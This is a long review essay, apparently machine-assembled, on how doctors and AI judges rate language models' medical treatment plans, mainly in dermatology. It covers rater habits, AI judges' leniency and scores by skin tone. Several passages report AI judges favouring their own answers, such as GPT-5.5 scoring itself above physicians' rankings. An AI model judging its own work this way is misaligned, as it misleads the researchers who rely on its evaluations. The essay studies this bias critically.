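A model's plan can also get a lower rating for following another country's practice, even if it proposes nothing new. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions, although approved drugs and the usual steps of care vary between countries.

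*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found this mismatch with local practice in epilepsy care. The researchers asked a model to predict, from clinic notes, which epilepsy drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe for children. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning traced its errors to Western prescribing defaults rather than missing medical knowledge. The researchers then had the model compare its predictions with the real prescriptions for 50 patients and write itself lessons about local practice. With these lessons, it matched the doctors' choices more often than it did with a plain prompt. The study shows that a few dozen local cases can correct much of the mismatch, and neither GPT-4o nor o3 had any. However, agreement with local doctors isn't proof of good treatment, since a model can also learn their mistakes.

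The dermatologists were all from the same country and probably shared many habits. Each had written a plan for the same case before scoring the others, so each had an answer in mind. In the 2026 survey, 215 dermatologists said they found treatment planning difficult in hard cases, and 58.1% of them dealt with it by consulting senior colleagues, which is one way that habits spread. A rater's preference for a familiar plan may reflect local knowledge rather than bias. For example, local dermatologists may know that a certain cream irritates their patients' skin or that patients in their city rarely come back for monitoring.

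GPT-4o's result is hard to explain under either account. It answered the same prompt, with no more information about India than o3 had, and did about as well as the average dermatologist. If Western habits hurt o3, it is unclear why they didn't also hurt GPT-4o. Perhaps o3 recommended specific expensive drugs where GPT-4o suggested standard ones, but checking this would require reading the plans.

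### Did the raters spot the models?

The dermatologists knew the study's design, so they may have tried to guess which plans came from a model, though Sengupta and Panda don't report asking them to. Research on recognising AI text mostly suggests that they would have struggled. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Doctors did worse in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), where five physicians read lists of possible diagnoses, each with its reasoning, and had to say whether a doctor or a model had written them. They were right in 26% of 62 attempts, clearly below the 50% expected by chance.

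Text from simple prompts does seem easier to recognise as AI-written. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read vignettes written by models. They attributed 77.8% of those from a plain prompt to AI, but only 14.7% of those from a much more detailed prompt. Sengupta and Panda used a plain prompt, but GPT-4 then rewrote every plan, so the dermatologists' plans would also have sounded like a model's. A prejudice against AI should also have hurt GPT-4o, which ranked in the middle of the dermatologists. If the raters recognised o3's plans, it was more likely by their content than their style.

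### Did the rewriting or the short prompt hurt o3?

Rewriting can lose information. When small models rephrased hospital notes in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026), one model kept 59% of the facts and another kept 81%, and both kept fewer in long notes. Rewriting can also add information. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts. In two of the styles tested, 29% and 19% of the rewrites contained a vital sign, test result or dose that the patient hadn't given. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that rewriting can change how certain a statement sounds.

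Small changes of this kind could matter in a three-sentence plan. Suppose a plan for the woman with eczema said to consider a biologic once tests had ruled out tuberculosis, but the rewrite said to start a biologic and test for tuberculosis. A careful dermatologist would mark the rewritten plan down for safety, although the original was correct.

GPT-4 probably didn't often lose detail when it rewrote the plans. It is much larger than the models that Liu and colleagues used, the plans were far shorter than hospital notes, and Sengupta and Panda checked every one. Gemini also ranked o3 first after reading the same rewritten plans, so they kept enough detail for one of the two judges to rate o3 highly. Lost detail might have lowered o3's scores from both judges, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed.

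The short prompt is a more likely explanation. It told the models not to "explain everything", and three sentences full of doses leave little room for reasons. Dermatologists already know the reasons for a standard plan, but they need to be told the reasons for an unusual one. Sengupta and Panda sensibly conclude that models must explain their unconventional recommendations if doctors are to accept them, but their own prompt discouraged o3 from doing so. The study therefore can't show whether the dermatologists would still have rejected o3's plans after reading its reasons.

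An eye-care study gives some idea of how doctors rate a model's plans when it can write at length. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 vignettes to Google's AMIE, which could search the web and revise its answer. Nine ophthalmologists compared its answers with those of the doctors who wrote the vignettes, without knowing which was which. They preferred AMIE's in 52.7% of 300 comparisons. They also judged its treatments appropriate and complete in 82.3% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the doctors' treatments.

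Preference for AMIE's answers fell with seniority. Residents chose them 67% of the time, fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) 55% and consultants 36%. There were only three raters at each level, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. Sevgi and colleagues think the consultants liked the doctors' shorter, more focused answers. If so, a longer prompt might have helped o3 with junior dermatologists and hurt it with senior ones. Sengupta and Panda's raters also differed widely in experience, but their paper doesn't report scores by experience level.

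Afterwards, Sevgi and colleagues also asked the ophthalmologists how AMIE's answers could be improved. The ophthalmologists wanted fewer tests and treatments, a clearer order of priority, and drugs available in their own country. The themes that Sevgi and colleagues drew from the comments don't include complaints that treatments were too new. These comments concerned a different specialty and model, but they are the kind of evidence that the dermatology study lacks, because nobody asked its raters for their reasons.

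### Perhaps the plans were just worse

The dermatologists may also have been right to rank o3's plans low. A plan could have contained a wrong dose, a drug that was unsafe before pregnancy or a treatment likely to darken brown skin again. Sengupta and Panda write that the low ranking may not reflect a failure by o3, but they report no independent check of its plans for errors. Gemini's high marks can't replace that check, because an AI judge may share the mistakes of the model it judges.

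Chance may also have played a part. o3's average over five plans was 0.41 points lower than GPT-4o's, and a single plan that scored about two points lower would be enough to produce that gap. The Wilcoxon result suggests that the two models' combined average fell below the dermatologists' in every case, so one bad plan probably doesn't fully explain why the models scored lower than the dermatologists. But it could explain much of the gap between o3 and both GPT-4o and the dermatologists.

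The paper's explanation for the scores, novelty, is possible, but the available evidence doesn't favor it over others. The scores would fit at least as well if the plans were too expensive or were given without reasons. Novelty would be the best explanation only if o3's plans contained new treatments, which nobody outside the study can check yet.

### What would settle it

It would help most if Sengupta and Panda released the 60 plans, before and after rewriting. A dermatologist and a pharmacist could then check whether each drug o3 recommended was on sale in India in April 2025, what it cost, which guidelines supported it and whether the dose was right. If o3's lowest-scoring plans contained cheap, familiar drugs, neither novelty nor cost could explain the scores. The individual scores would show whether one plan lowered o3's overall score and whether senior dermatologists gave lower scores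 than junior ones.

Telling whether dermatologists found o3's treatments unfamiliar or infeasible would take a new experiment. Researchers could give o3's plans to three groups of Indian dermatologists: one with no extra information, one with a short summary of the evidence for each treatment, and one with a note that the drug is available and the patient's insurance will pay for it. If the summary raised the scores, the dermatologists probably hadn't known the evidence. If the note raised them, the problem was cost or access. If neither did, the researchers should look for mistakes in the plans. They could also rerun the models with a prompt that gives the patient's location and what the patient can afford, and that allows a sentence of reasons.

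## Can an AI judge settle which plan is better?

An AI judge is a language model that scores what people or other models have written. Gemini, acting as a judge, ranked both models' dermatology plans above every doctor's. How much that ranking means depends on how reliable AI judges are. Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly by comparing AI judges' scores with physicians'. The judges did well on narrow questions with a clear answer. On open-ended questions, they often disagreed with physicians and with each other, and some favoured their own work. These tests can show whether a model could stand in for a panel of physicians, but not whether the panel's judgments were correct.

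### How an AI judge works

The judge is usually an ordinary model with a special prompt. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, began their prompt by telling the model that it was "an expert US physician serving as an evaluator". They then gave it a medical question with two answers, A and B, and asked which was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. For each quality, the model chose one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The persona probably matters less than it seems to, since Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research showing that a role label alone doesn't guarantee better performance.

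A judge can choose between two answers, which is called pairwise comparison. It can also score each answer on a scale, as Gemini did with the dermatology plans, or decide whether each answer meets the criteria in a rubric. For the woman with acne who wants to conceive, one criterion might be that the plan avoids isotretinoin, which is much easier to check than whether the plan deserves a 7 or an 8.

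Some judges also get a reference answer, so they mostly have to compare two texts instead of relying on what they learned about medicine in training. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 judged models' written diagnoses of skin images by comparing them with expert-verified texts. It gave 0 to 5 points on each of six dimensions, including accuracy and safety. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 partly so that no model would score its own work.

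Researchers use AI judges mainly because physicians are expensive and hard to recruit. Feng and colleagues sent their survey to 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed it. Bokov and colleagues had a model score 3,040 reports on up to eight criteria each. In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for all the rubric scoring in a comparison that covered 24 hospital departments and 53 measures.

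### Leniency, self-preference and length

A judge that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking until scores reach the top of the scale. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* (Hauptman, Copley and colleagues, 2026), six physicians and ten models scored 11 research proposals on light treatment for psoriasis. On a scale of 1 to 5, the models' scores averaged 1.9 points higher than the physicians'. All ten models gave full marks for accuracy to the proposals by ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1, which the physicians had given 3.5 and 3.2, so the models could not have scored a more accurate proposal any higher.

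Self-preference means that a judge overrates its own answers, or those of closely related models, by more than it overrates other answers. Measuring it requires subtracting the judge's general leniency. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four models judged their own answers and one another's. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of the same answers. But GPT-5.5 also approved the other models' answers at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than the other judges did, so only about 11 points of the 16-point gap look like self-preference. With 50 answers, a gap of that size for one model could be chance. Across all four models, the tendency to favour their own answers was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

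Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, express the same idea as a ratio:

self-preference = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which judges check medical chat answers against written criteria, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave its own answers a bonus of about 4 points out of 100. A small Gemma model gave its own answers a bonus of nearly 11 points, while two Llama models had ratios below 1. Pombal and colleagues had no correct verdicts for HealthBench, so they used the majority vote of five models. Self-preference is not just a difference in taste, because GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works.

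In an instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognise its own answer next to another. Gemini wrote none of the dermatology plans, so strict self-preference can't explain its ranking. A weaker form might, since most models probably share some training data or have been trained on each other's output.

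Physicians may also have length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of content. In Feng and colleagues' study, every AI system beat its competitors on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. A longer answer can easily be more complete, but there is no obvious reason its facts should be more accurate. Physicians and AI judges agreed most closely on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. If they share a length bias, their agreement makes the AI judge look better than it is.

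### Ranking answers to doctors' questions

Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool for doctors, during one week of June 2026. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. Physicians in the relevant specialty compared the answers in pairs without knowing which system had written each one. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

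The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five qualities, and the AI judges generally agreed, but the two groups disagreed about the order of the other systems. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each AI judge's rankings matched the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. The average tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5.

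Comparing four systems two at a time on five qualities gives 30 pairs. If the averages cover all five qualities, as they appear to, Gemini put 22 of the 30 pairs in the same order as the physicians, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12. Random guessing would match about 15. The physicians had ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, but as a judge GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

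With only four systems, tau is a crude measure, because swapping two neighbours lowers it by a third of a point even if they were practically tied. On accuracy, the physicians put Claude and Gemini within one percentage point of each other, so a judge could lose that much just by reversing them. This might explain some of the low correlations, but not GPT-5.5's, since the physicians clearly placed its answers below the others. Feng and colleagues also ran the judges with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might have helped, although Pombal and colleagues found that it didn't reduce self-preference in their instruction-following test.

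### Scoring management cases

Ranking chat answers is quite different from scoring a treatment plan. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) studied a more similar task in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given in seven earlier studies, then had eight models score the same responses using the same rubrics. On each of five tasks, they compared how often a model agreed with the physicians to how often the physicians agreed with each other. No model matched the physicians' rate of agreement on all five tasks, though the best of the three commercial models did on three.

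The commercial models fell short on the task most relevant to treatment plans, which used the five management cases from Goh and colleagues' study.

| Judge | Case scores within 10% of the physicians' | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 0.75 |
| PrecepTron | 80% | 0.78 |
| Another physician | 95% | 0.90 |

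Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. By kappa, the commercial models were almost as good as another physician. The two columns differ partly because Buckley and colleagues calculated kappa question by question, using a weighted version that penalizes small misses only lightly. The percentages use the total for each case, where small misses in the same direction add up. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, had a respectable kappa of 0.60 but came within 10% on only 17% of cases.

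Which column matters depends on the purpose. If a judge is slightly too strict on every plan, it may still compare doctors' plans with a model's fairly, but its scores are not a reliable way to decide whether a plan is good enough.

Buckley and colleagues built their own judge, PrecepTron, by further training Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points across the five tasks, and on three of them it matched or beat the agreement between physicians. Management was not among those three. Training on two of the five management cases raised agreement from 72% to 80%, level with Gemini but well short of the 95% between physicians. Giving the untrained model a few scored examples or a better prompt did not reliably help.

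Buckley and colleagues also checked whether the three commercial judges favoured their own answers, and found no systematic self-preference. That seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5. The two studies used different model versions, but their different question formats may also explain the conflict. A rubric that awards points for specific steps leaves less room for taste than a question about which of two answers is more useful. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with rubrics, though, so a rubric can't be relied on to remove it.

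### Judging caution

Good management often requires admitting that information is missing. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations, then had four models reply. A good reply would notice the gap, ask about it or avoid firm conclusions.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, rated 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model wrote them. The stricter of the two independent clinicians approved 52% and the other 70%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.5 approved 84%, Claude Opus 4.8 80%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72% and Grok 4.3 66%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other.

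The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened prompts behind these replies, Afrasyab considered 14 still answerable, and 7 were writing or administrative tasks in which caution hardly mattered. The judges looked worse without the unsuitable prompts. Their average approval rate was then 29 points above the rate based on the raters' majority verdict, compared with 21 points for all 50 replies.

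AI judges also rarely decline to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to exam questions and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of the best never did. Four of the five models that had also written answers rated their own answers 8 to 16 points more favourably than unrelated models did.

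One remedy is to use several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In Feng and colleagues' study, a jury of the three models had a tau of −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. In the German study, the best combination of five judges was practically no better than the best single judge. Even when all four of Afrasyab's judges approved a reply, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

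### Where AI judges do well

The evidence for AI judges is stronger on narrower tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies and finds moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, though agreement varies with the task, the rubric and the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges using GPT-5.1 identified the diagnoses and next steps in models' answers and checked whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. A clinician's review found that at least 95% of what each judge marked was correct, and that each judge marked at least 96% of what it should have. In the German study, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus nearly as closely as a typical physician did (kappa 0.694 against 0.709).

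In all of these examples, the judge could compare the text with something definite, such as a reference answer. Deciding which of two treatments suits a hesitant patient is a different kind of task. Bokov and colleagues describe a study of five AI judges in which even the best matched clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. They conclude that researchers should check a judge separately on each criterion, since one that can recognise a complete answer may still be poor at recognising a safe one. This seems to be the minimum a study of treatment plans should do before relying on an AI judge.

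### Whose judgement should count?

All these tests use physicians as the standard, but that standard is unreliable. When two of Feng and colleagues' physicians compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on verifiability. Such low agreement between physicians prevents any judge from agreeing closely with them.

Physicians may also favour tools they know. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 33.8 percentage points among account holders and by 22.6 points among the others. Familiarity may explain some of that difference, but people who like a tool's style of answer are also more likely to sign up for it. Physicians without accounts still preferred OpenEvidence, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The company also supplied the questions,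 ran the survey and paid the raters, although the researchers had no affiliation with it and analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

Another panel reached nearly the opposite result. Feng and colleagues discuss a study in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities. The study's questions came from users of a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions, which came from neither group of users, but by a smaller margin. An AI judge could not agree with both panels.

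Suppose that dermatologists pick the better of two plans 70% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them on 70% of pairs. A judge that copied them exactly would agree on every pair, so it would score higher on agreement than the perfect judge despite being wrong on 30% of pairs. The level of agreement therefore doesn't prove an AI judge right or wrong. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron takes on the preferences and biases of the panel it learned from and doesn't decide the clinical question independently.

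A shared rubric can also mislead both the physician and the AI judge. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the beginning of some management cases, followed by the question. On four of five questions, it earned at least 80% of the marks after seeing no more than about 40 words of the case. PrecepTron's marking may have been generous, but Buckley and colleagues don't think that fully explains the scores. They suspect that the questions gave away important details and that the rubrics reward good guesses. If so, a physician and an AI judge could agree on the mark for a plan that ignores most of what is specific to the patient.

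If a hospital wants to know whether its dermatologists would accept a model's plans, a judge that predicts their opinions is still useful. Such a judge can also apply an old panel's standards to a new model. PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies in this way without any new marking by physicians. Buckley and colleagues suggest training judges on different panels, such as specialists and generalists, to see whether a study's conclusion changes. Separate judges could also be trained on Indian and American dermatologists. If the two judges ranked the plans differently, the result would depend on local practice as well as on the plans.

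### What could break the tie?

When dermatologists and an AI judge disagree, another opinion of the same kind won't help much. Settling the disagreement requires evidence independent of both, most obviously patients' outcomes. Researchers could randomly assign similar patients with psoriasis to one plan or the other, then compare skin improvement and side effects. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and it is impossible when the patients are invented. It also wouldn't settle how to weigh clearer skin against a patient's dread of injections, which is more the patient's decision than any judge's.

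Guidelines are quicker to apply, and any judge, human or AI, can use them to catch a wrong dose or a forgotten blood test. But physicians write them, so the guidelines are not fully independent of physicians' habits, and they can lag behind new treatments. If o3's plans really were ahead of common practice, they might score lower against a guideline for the same reason that the dermatologists marked them down.

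In a harm review, reviewers answer a narrower question, which is whether the plan could hurt this patient and how badly. They still have to use judgement, but they must name a specific danger, which someone else can then check. Such a review could show that a plan was dangerous, but not which of two safe plans was better. Bokov and colleagues note that even when experts review a real case a second time, it isn't always possible to say objectively whose opinion was more accurate.

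Researchers could also test the judges by planting errors. They could take a sound plan, make a copy with a tenfold overdose or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and have dermatologists and AI judges rate both versions at different times. The researchers would already know which version is worse, so they wouldn't need to treat either group's ratings as the standard. If Gemini gave both versions an 8, its ranking of the original plans would deserve little weight. If it caught errors that the dermatologists missed, that would be a good reason to take its disagreement with them seriously.

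## What do other dermatology studies show?

Few dermatology studies other than Sengupta and Panda's include plans written by doctors. In studies where the models were given the diagnosis, their advice was mostly sound, though two dermatologists gave lower ratings to plans for patients with darker skin. A good plan for the wrong disease may not help the patient, and when the models had to diagnose from photographs, even two of the strongest models of October 2026 were wrong more often than right.

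### Plans for a known diagnosis

Mijares and colleagues compared Dermflow, the commercial program that questions patients about their skin, with Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model that they ran in July 2025. They chose 87 photographs from two public collections. Sixty showed rashes, infections and bites, including eczema, psoriasis and impetigo, and 27 showed growths, from harmless skin tags to squamous cell carcinoma. A third of the photographs showed light skin, a third medium and a third dark. For each diagnosis, the researchers wrote one patient history and used it for every skin tone.

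Dermflow questioned each imaginary patient and received answers only to the questions it asked. Both systems then received the correct diagnosis and the history Dermflow had collected, and each wrote a plan. Two dermatologists scored the plans without knowing which system had written them.

Plans by Dermflow, a specialised product, averaged 3.89 out of 5, and those by Claude, a general-purpose model given the same information, averaged 3.92. Given the margins of error, a true gap of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. There were no doctors' plans for comparison. Dermflow did far better at diagnosis, listing the right answer in 86.2% of cases against Claude's 24.1%, but in that test Claude saw only the photograph. The patient histories may also have helped more than a real patient's account would, because clinicians wrote them in precise medical language to be typical of each disease.

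Prava Medical, an American company, makes Dermflow and keeps its prompts secret. After the study, the researchers discovered that a software fault had limited Dermflow to about 500 characters of history. If the fault also affected the plans, Dermflow had less information than Claude and might do better once repaired.

### Why did plans for darker skin score lower?

Mijares and colleagues grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (palest) to VI (darkest). A plan's score depended much more on the patient's skin type than on which system wrote the plan.

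| Skin type | Dermflow | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| III–IV | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| V–VI | 3.47 | 3.44 |

Dermflow's score fell by 0.73 points from the lightest skin group to the darkest, and Claude's fell by 0.91. Within each group, the two systems' scores differed by no more than 0.15 points. Every group had the same mix of diagnoses, so harder diseases can't explain the drop.

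Most of the fall in scores came from rashes and similar conditions. Mijares and colleagues found no significant fall for growths, but with only nine growths per group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Each group also had 20 rashes or similar conditions. If the scores for growths stayed level, the scores for these 20 must have dropped by about 1.1 points for Dermflow and 1.3 for Claude.

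Mijares and colleagues think the models' training data may be the cause. The rules for cutting out a skin cancer are much the same for everyone, but treatment for a rash may depend on skin colour. Light treatment, for example, works differently in darker skin and carries a different risk of leaving dark patches. A model trained on few texts about rashes in darker skin might therefore write worse plans for treating those rashes.

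Gaps in the training data could explain the fall only if the model had information about the patient's skin colour. Both systems were given the photographs in the diagnosis test, but the methods section lists only the diagnosis and the history as material for the plans. If the photographs were no longer available at that stage, only the history could have revealed the patient's skin colour.

The histories started out identical, but the versions used for planning may have differed, because Dermflow collected only part of each one and its questions may have depended on how the skin looked. Redness is harder to see on dark skin. If Dermflow's questions were less useful for those patients, both systems would have planned from less complete histories and scored lower on nearly everything. This fits the results, since scores fell on all eight items. But Dermflow found the right diagnosis almost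 as often in the darkest group (82.8%) as in the lightest (86.2%), so its questions can't have been much worse for diagnosis. They could still have missed information that matters mainly for treatment, such as which creams the patient had already tried.

The raters may also have scored plans for patients with dark skin more strictly. Mijares and colleagues suggest that dermatologists might look harder at these plans because they know that such patients have often had poorer care. This could be a bias, but it could also be correct. Suppose two patients with eczema, one pale and one dark-skinned, get the same plan, and it doesn't mention the dark marks that inflammation can leave. The omission hardly matters for the pale patient but may matter a great deal for the dark-skinned one, because the marks can last longer than the rash. A rater would then be right to give the second patient's plan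 a lower score. But this should mostly affect the scores for treatment and counselling, and it's less clear why it would lower the scores for diagnostic tests.

Two inexpensive experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask dermatologists to score the same plan twice, first beside a photograph of light skin and, weeks later, beside one of dark skin. Any difference in the scores would have to come from the raters or from the patients' different needs. Researchers could also give a model the same full history twice, changing only the stated skin type, and see whether the plan got worse.

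Plans written by dermatologists for the same patients would help explain the gap. If those plans also scored lower for patients with darker skin, the models would not be the only cause, and might not be a cause at all. If they scored equally well across skin tones, a hospital using either system would have good reason to worry about giving patients with darker skin worse care.

### Checking treatments against a reference work

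In *Implementing GPT‐4 Learning Models in Dermatology*, Naik, Vien and Tran (2026) asked ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, about diseases rather than patients. Each summarised 33 common skin conditions and listed treatments by severity. A dermatologist compared the lists with UpToDate, an online reference work that many doctors use. Average agreement was 64.9% for ChatGPT and 31.4% for Copilot.

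Copilot's figure looks alarming, but it mostly reflects shorter lists. The published averages and counts allow a rough check of what "concordance" measured:

| | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments suggested, all conditions | about 302 | about 138 |
| Suggestions not in UpToDate | 166 | 68 |
| Matches | about 136 | about 70 |
| Matches as a share of UpToDate's 206 or so treatments | 66% | 34% |
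| Matches as a share of the model's own suggestions | 45% | 51% |

The figures in the fourth row are close to the reported concordance, so concordance was almost certainly the share of UpToDate's treatments that each model also named. Copilot listed about four treatments per condition and UpToDate about six, so Copilot could not have scored much above two-thirds even if all its suggestions had matched. Copilot's suggestions were slightly more likely than ChatGPT's to appear in UpToDate.

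A doctor who wants to see every option would prefer ChatGPT's longer lists. But a patient usually needs one or two treatments, and naming nine doesn't show that a model could choose among them.

A suggestion missing from UpToDate wasn't necessarily wrong. ChatGPT listed imiquimod cream for basal cell carcinoma. Naik and colleagues call it effective, but it counted as a mismatch because UpToDate's article didn't mention it. They reviewed all the unmatched suggestions and judged only one from each model harmful.

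That is reassuring about the models' general knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a plan is safe, because no patient was involved. Isotretinoin would pass this check as an acne treatment, even though the woman in Sengupta and Panda's vignette who wants to conceive shouldn't take it. The dermatologist also counted a suggestion as harmless if it was unlikely to hurt the patient, so a useless treatment might well have passed.

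Naik and colleagues also scored the texts with DISCERN, a set of 16 questions about the quality of health information. Both models averaged about 2.3, which counts as poor, and UpToDate scored only 3.08, which counts as fair. The models' texts scored low partly because they contained little about risks and benefits or about which treatment to try first. Naik and colleagues hadn't asked the models for risks or sources, so a better prompt might have raised the scores.

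Neither model adjusted its treatments for darker skin or warned of particular risks. If Dermflow and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote similarly generic plans, raters could have scored the plans lower for patients with darker skin even though the plans hadn't changed.

These results are best read as a record of how older models performed. ChatGPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, almost two years before the latest update to the UpToDate articles, so it may have missed some treatments because they were new. Copilot could search the web but still matched fewer treatments, which fits the explanation that list length mattered most.

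### Psoriasis guidelines

Nebehat and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, 31 clinical questions with clearer answers, drawn from the 2021 American psoriasis guidelines. Two dermatologists judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements. Both models agreed with the guidelines on 87.1% of the questions, according to Practical Dermatology's *ChatGPT and DeepSeek Largely Align With Psoriasis Treatment Guidelines* (2026).

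ChatGPT and DeepSeek agreed with the guidelines more often when the recommendation was stronger. Both matched every strong recommendation. For moderate recommendations, ChatGPT matched 87.5% and DeepSeek 81.3%. Where evidence was limited, DeepSeek seemed to do much better, matching 66.7% compared with ChatGPT's 33.3%.

That last gap is one question. All these percentages are possible only if the 31 questions covered 12 strong recommendations, 16 moderate ones and 3 with limited evidence. DeepSeek matched two of the three limited-evidence recommendations and ChatGPT matched one. ChatGPT's lead on the moderate recommendations was also one question, 14 to 13. The study therefore gives no real reason to prefer either model, and the overall figure of 87.1% (27 out of 31) is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 95%.

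The models answered all 12 questions on strong recommendations correctly, which matters because a plan should rarely get these treatments wrong. Only three questions involved limited evidence, too few to show how a model behaves when the guidelines are uncertain and doctors most need to use judgement.

The psoriasis study required only one acceptable answer to each question, while Naik and colleagues gave full marks only for naming every treatment in UpToDate's summary. Because the grading differed, the figure of 87.1% doesn't show that these models did better on psoriasis than ChatGPT-4 did on skin disease in general.

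### When the model has to read the skin

Outside such studies, nobody gives the model a correct diagnosis. A patient or a general doctor may have only a photograph and a few facts. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested how well models diagnose skin cancer from photographs alone.

Lynch, a dermatologist, drew 200 lesions at random from a public collection. A laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis under the microscope. Half the lesions were harmless moles or seborrhoeic keratoses, warty growths that need no treatment. The rest were cancers or actinic keratoses, rough patches of sun damage that can turn into cancer.

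GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 received two images of every lesion, an ordinary close-up and a magnified image taken through a dermatoscope. The models had to choose from six diagnoses or answer "unsure", and indicate whether the patient could safely go home with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up.

Lynch compared them with Inception v3, an image classifier that Google published in 2015. It only assigns images to categories, so it can't write a plan or discuss a case. Lynch trained it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images, after removing every photograph of the test lesions and of the patients who had them.

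| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra right | Claude Fable 5.1 right | Inception v3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

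The classifier's overall lead is too large to be due to chance, but its lead on melanoma could be. There were only 30 melanomas, so the scores of 8, 11 and 13 could easily be in a different order in another sample.

The test was hard because doctors had found every lesion, even the harmless ones, suspicious enough to biopsy. Doctors in an ordinary clinic would see many more moles that are obviously harmless. The classifier also had an advantage, because its training set included thousands of similar images from the archive of the same international project that released the test collection. None of the training images showed the test lesions themselves.

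The LLMs might also have done better with a patient history. Lynch didn't give them the patient's age or say how fast the lesion had grown, which a doctor normally would. The classifier had no history either, so the comparison is a fair test of reading images, but it tells us less about what an LLM could do in a consultation.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong plan

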